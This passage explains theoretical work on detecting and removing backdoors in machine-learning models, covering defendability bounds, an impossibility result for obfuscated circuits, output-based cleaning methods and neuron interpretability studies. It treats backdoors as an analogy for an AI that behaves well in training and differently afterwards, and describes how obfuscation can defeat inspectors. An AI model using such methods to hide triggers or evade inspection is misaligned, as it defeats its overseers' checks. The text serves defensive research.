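3. The attacker sees x* and chooses another function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on a random input with probability at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs. They must accept the pair if it is the honest one and reject it if it contains the backdoor.

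The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

The order of the first two steps matters because it stops the attacker from tailoring f to x*. Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could let f output 1 only on x* and f* output 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

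### How learning helps the defender

How well a defender with unlimited time can do depends on the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, the class of programs that accept numbers at or above some cut-off has VC dimension 1, because some cut-offs accept 50 and others reject it, but no cut-off accepts 50 and rejects 60.

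If F has VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and only then.

A larger ε defeats the defender. Suppose F can label a set of d inputs in every possible way. The attacker uses only these inputs, gives them random labels and then flips the label of x*, which changes the answer on only one of the d inputs. The labels are still completely random after the flip, so the defender can't tell from them that one was flipped.

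When ε is smaller, the defender can predict what the answer should have been:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function received. The chance that any of them falls where f and f* differ is at most about one in five.
2. Use a learning method to predict the answer on the suspicious input from these examples.
3. Repeat with new examples, and reject if most predictions disagree with the function's own answer.

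With a d of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. The backdoored function has to be unusual to differ on x* and almost nowhere else, and learning from a limited sample tends to produce a more ordinary function without that exception.

The general learning method behind this theorem takes exponential time. But for some classes, a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find a function that is probably almost always right. Such classes are called efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. Using that algorithm in the second step gives a polynomial-time defence, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. This result requires ε to be below one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ.

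The converse is false if everyone has access to a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that nobody can learn efficiently. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would give a similar example without an oracle.

Decision trees are a more practical example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A random input then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more checks deep. If x* reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*, the two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least 1 in 2^(a+b) of all inputs.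 With ε = 2^(−60), a and b must add up to at least 60. Since a is almost certainly below 30, b is almost certainly above 30. The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject the input if it reaches depth 30.

### Why some circuits cannot be defended

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and iO exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. An attacker can then keep every polynomial-time defender's success rate at most negligibly above 50%, even when f and f* differ on a single input.

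The defender's obstacle is computing time. With unlimited time, it would almost always win. Circuits that can be described in a million bits have VC dimension at most a million. If they take 128 input bits and all inputs are equally likely, changing a circuit's output on one input gives ε = 2^(−128), far below one in a million.

The result carries over to ReLU networks, because anyone with an efficient defence for all networks could apply it to a circuit by first replacing the gates with ReLU units. The theorem concerns the whole class, so it does not show that every circuit or network is hard to defend. Small decision trees, for example, are polynomial-size circuits and are easy to defend. Christiano and colleagues leave the question open for circuits whose depth grows only as the logarithm of n.

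### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues remove backdoors without trying to detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their methods use only the model's outputs, so they work equally well on an obfuscated network.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 20 + 30, we pick a random number such as 57 and use the program to compute 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. We then use it to add the two results, which gives 50. All three calculations are correct more than half the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right result.

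The same approach works for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x + 1 and the supplier has changed the model's answer at x = 0.5. The answers at 0.1 and 0.3 are still 1.2 and 1.6, and the straight line through them gives 2 at 0.5. When the model takes many input numbers, the method picks two random points on a line with the suspicious input, extends the line through their answers, and takes the median over many repetitions. Each point, considered alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, so the supplier can't spoil the answers at many of them without making the model visibly inaccurate. Averaging the answers close to the suspicious input would not be safe, because the supplier could have changed all of those.

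This basic method needs no new training examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number n of input numbers, but it can magnify errors by a factor of 20n. For a 28 × 28 image, keeping the final error to at most 0.1 requires the original model to be accurate to within about 0.000006 on most inputs. A more elaborate version magnifies errors less if the errors in the correct labels are random rather than malicious. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials of degree d by using d + 1 points on each line, but the errors can then grow roughly as (nd²)^d.

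Their other method cleans a whole model at once, for functions they call Fourier-heavy. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which is 1 or −1 depending on whether a particular group of the bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. In a Fourier-heavy function, every weight is either zero or has an absolute value of at least some threshold τ. Examples include functions that depend on only a few of the bits, and shallow decision trees.

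Suppose τ = 0.3, and the model and the heavy function each have an average squared error of at most 0.0025. The model's weights are then within 0.1 of the heavy function's. A weight that should be at least 0.3 in size is still at least 0.2, and one that should be zero is at most 0.1. A known algorithm can therefore query the model and find exactly the right parities. The defender then uses trusted examples to measure the weights of those parities again. The cleaned model is essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, so this removes any backdoor.

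The two theories make nearly opposite assumptions about the attacker.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data and the correct function | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the suspicious input | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender sees of the model | Its full description | Only its answers |
| Whether correct labels may contain noise | No | Yes |
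| What the defender must do | Decide whether the input is a trigger | Give an accurate answer that the supplier could not have steered |

Cleaning a purchased model has to take less work than training a new one, or there would be no point in buying it. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this can't be true for every distribution of data, because in general an algorithm that queries a model learns no faster than one that uses random examples. Their theorems also assume uniformly distributed inputs, but uniformly random pixels look like static and uniformly random words are gibberish. The methods therefore do not yet apply to image classifiers or language models, and the researchers call their evidence for real models preliminary.

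### Inspecting the network before obfuscation

If the company cooperated, an inspector could study the original network instead of the obfuscated file. The company could also give them the coin tosses that the obfuscator used, so that they could repeat the procedure and check that it produces exactly the published file. Apart from small conversion errors, whatever the inspector had learned about the original's behaviour would also be true of the published network.

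The original network without the coin tosses would not be enough, because the inspector would have to check that two circuits compute the same function. The inspector could instead watch the company run the obfuscator, or run it themselves.

The original model may have a backdoor too, so inspectors would also want to see how the developers trained it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training process and data may contain enough information to expose a trigger even if the model is obfuscated. In their impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the backdoored circuit could easily detect the trigger.

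These checks require the company to trust an inspector with its secrets, and customers to trust the inspector's report. They don't help someone who finds an obfuscated network online and knows nothing about its origin.

### Trained networks and worst-case circuits

The impossibility theorem concerns circuits that someone designed to resist inspection. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training but differently afterwards. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their iO-based construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in some informal sense.

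Recent work suggests that trained networks are easier to read than many researchers believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examines the neurons of language models, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also finds that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them.

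Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons contribute to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

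This readability already helps with inspection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it. Obfuscating such a model would take away the evidence that the knowledge is still there.

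However, readable neurons do not make a whole computation easy to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, an inspector who understands 98% of them in a model with a million neurons still has 40,000 left to explain, and a backdoor may need very few.

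The interpretability results are encouraging for inspectors of ordinary trained networks, but they don't weaken the theorem about obfuscated ones. They also make deliberate obfuscation easier to spot, because a network full of logic gates and ciphertexts looks nothing like one produced by ordinary training. An inspector could refuse to approve any such network, but that would also exclude honest companies that obfuscate their networks to protect trade secrets.
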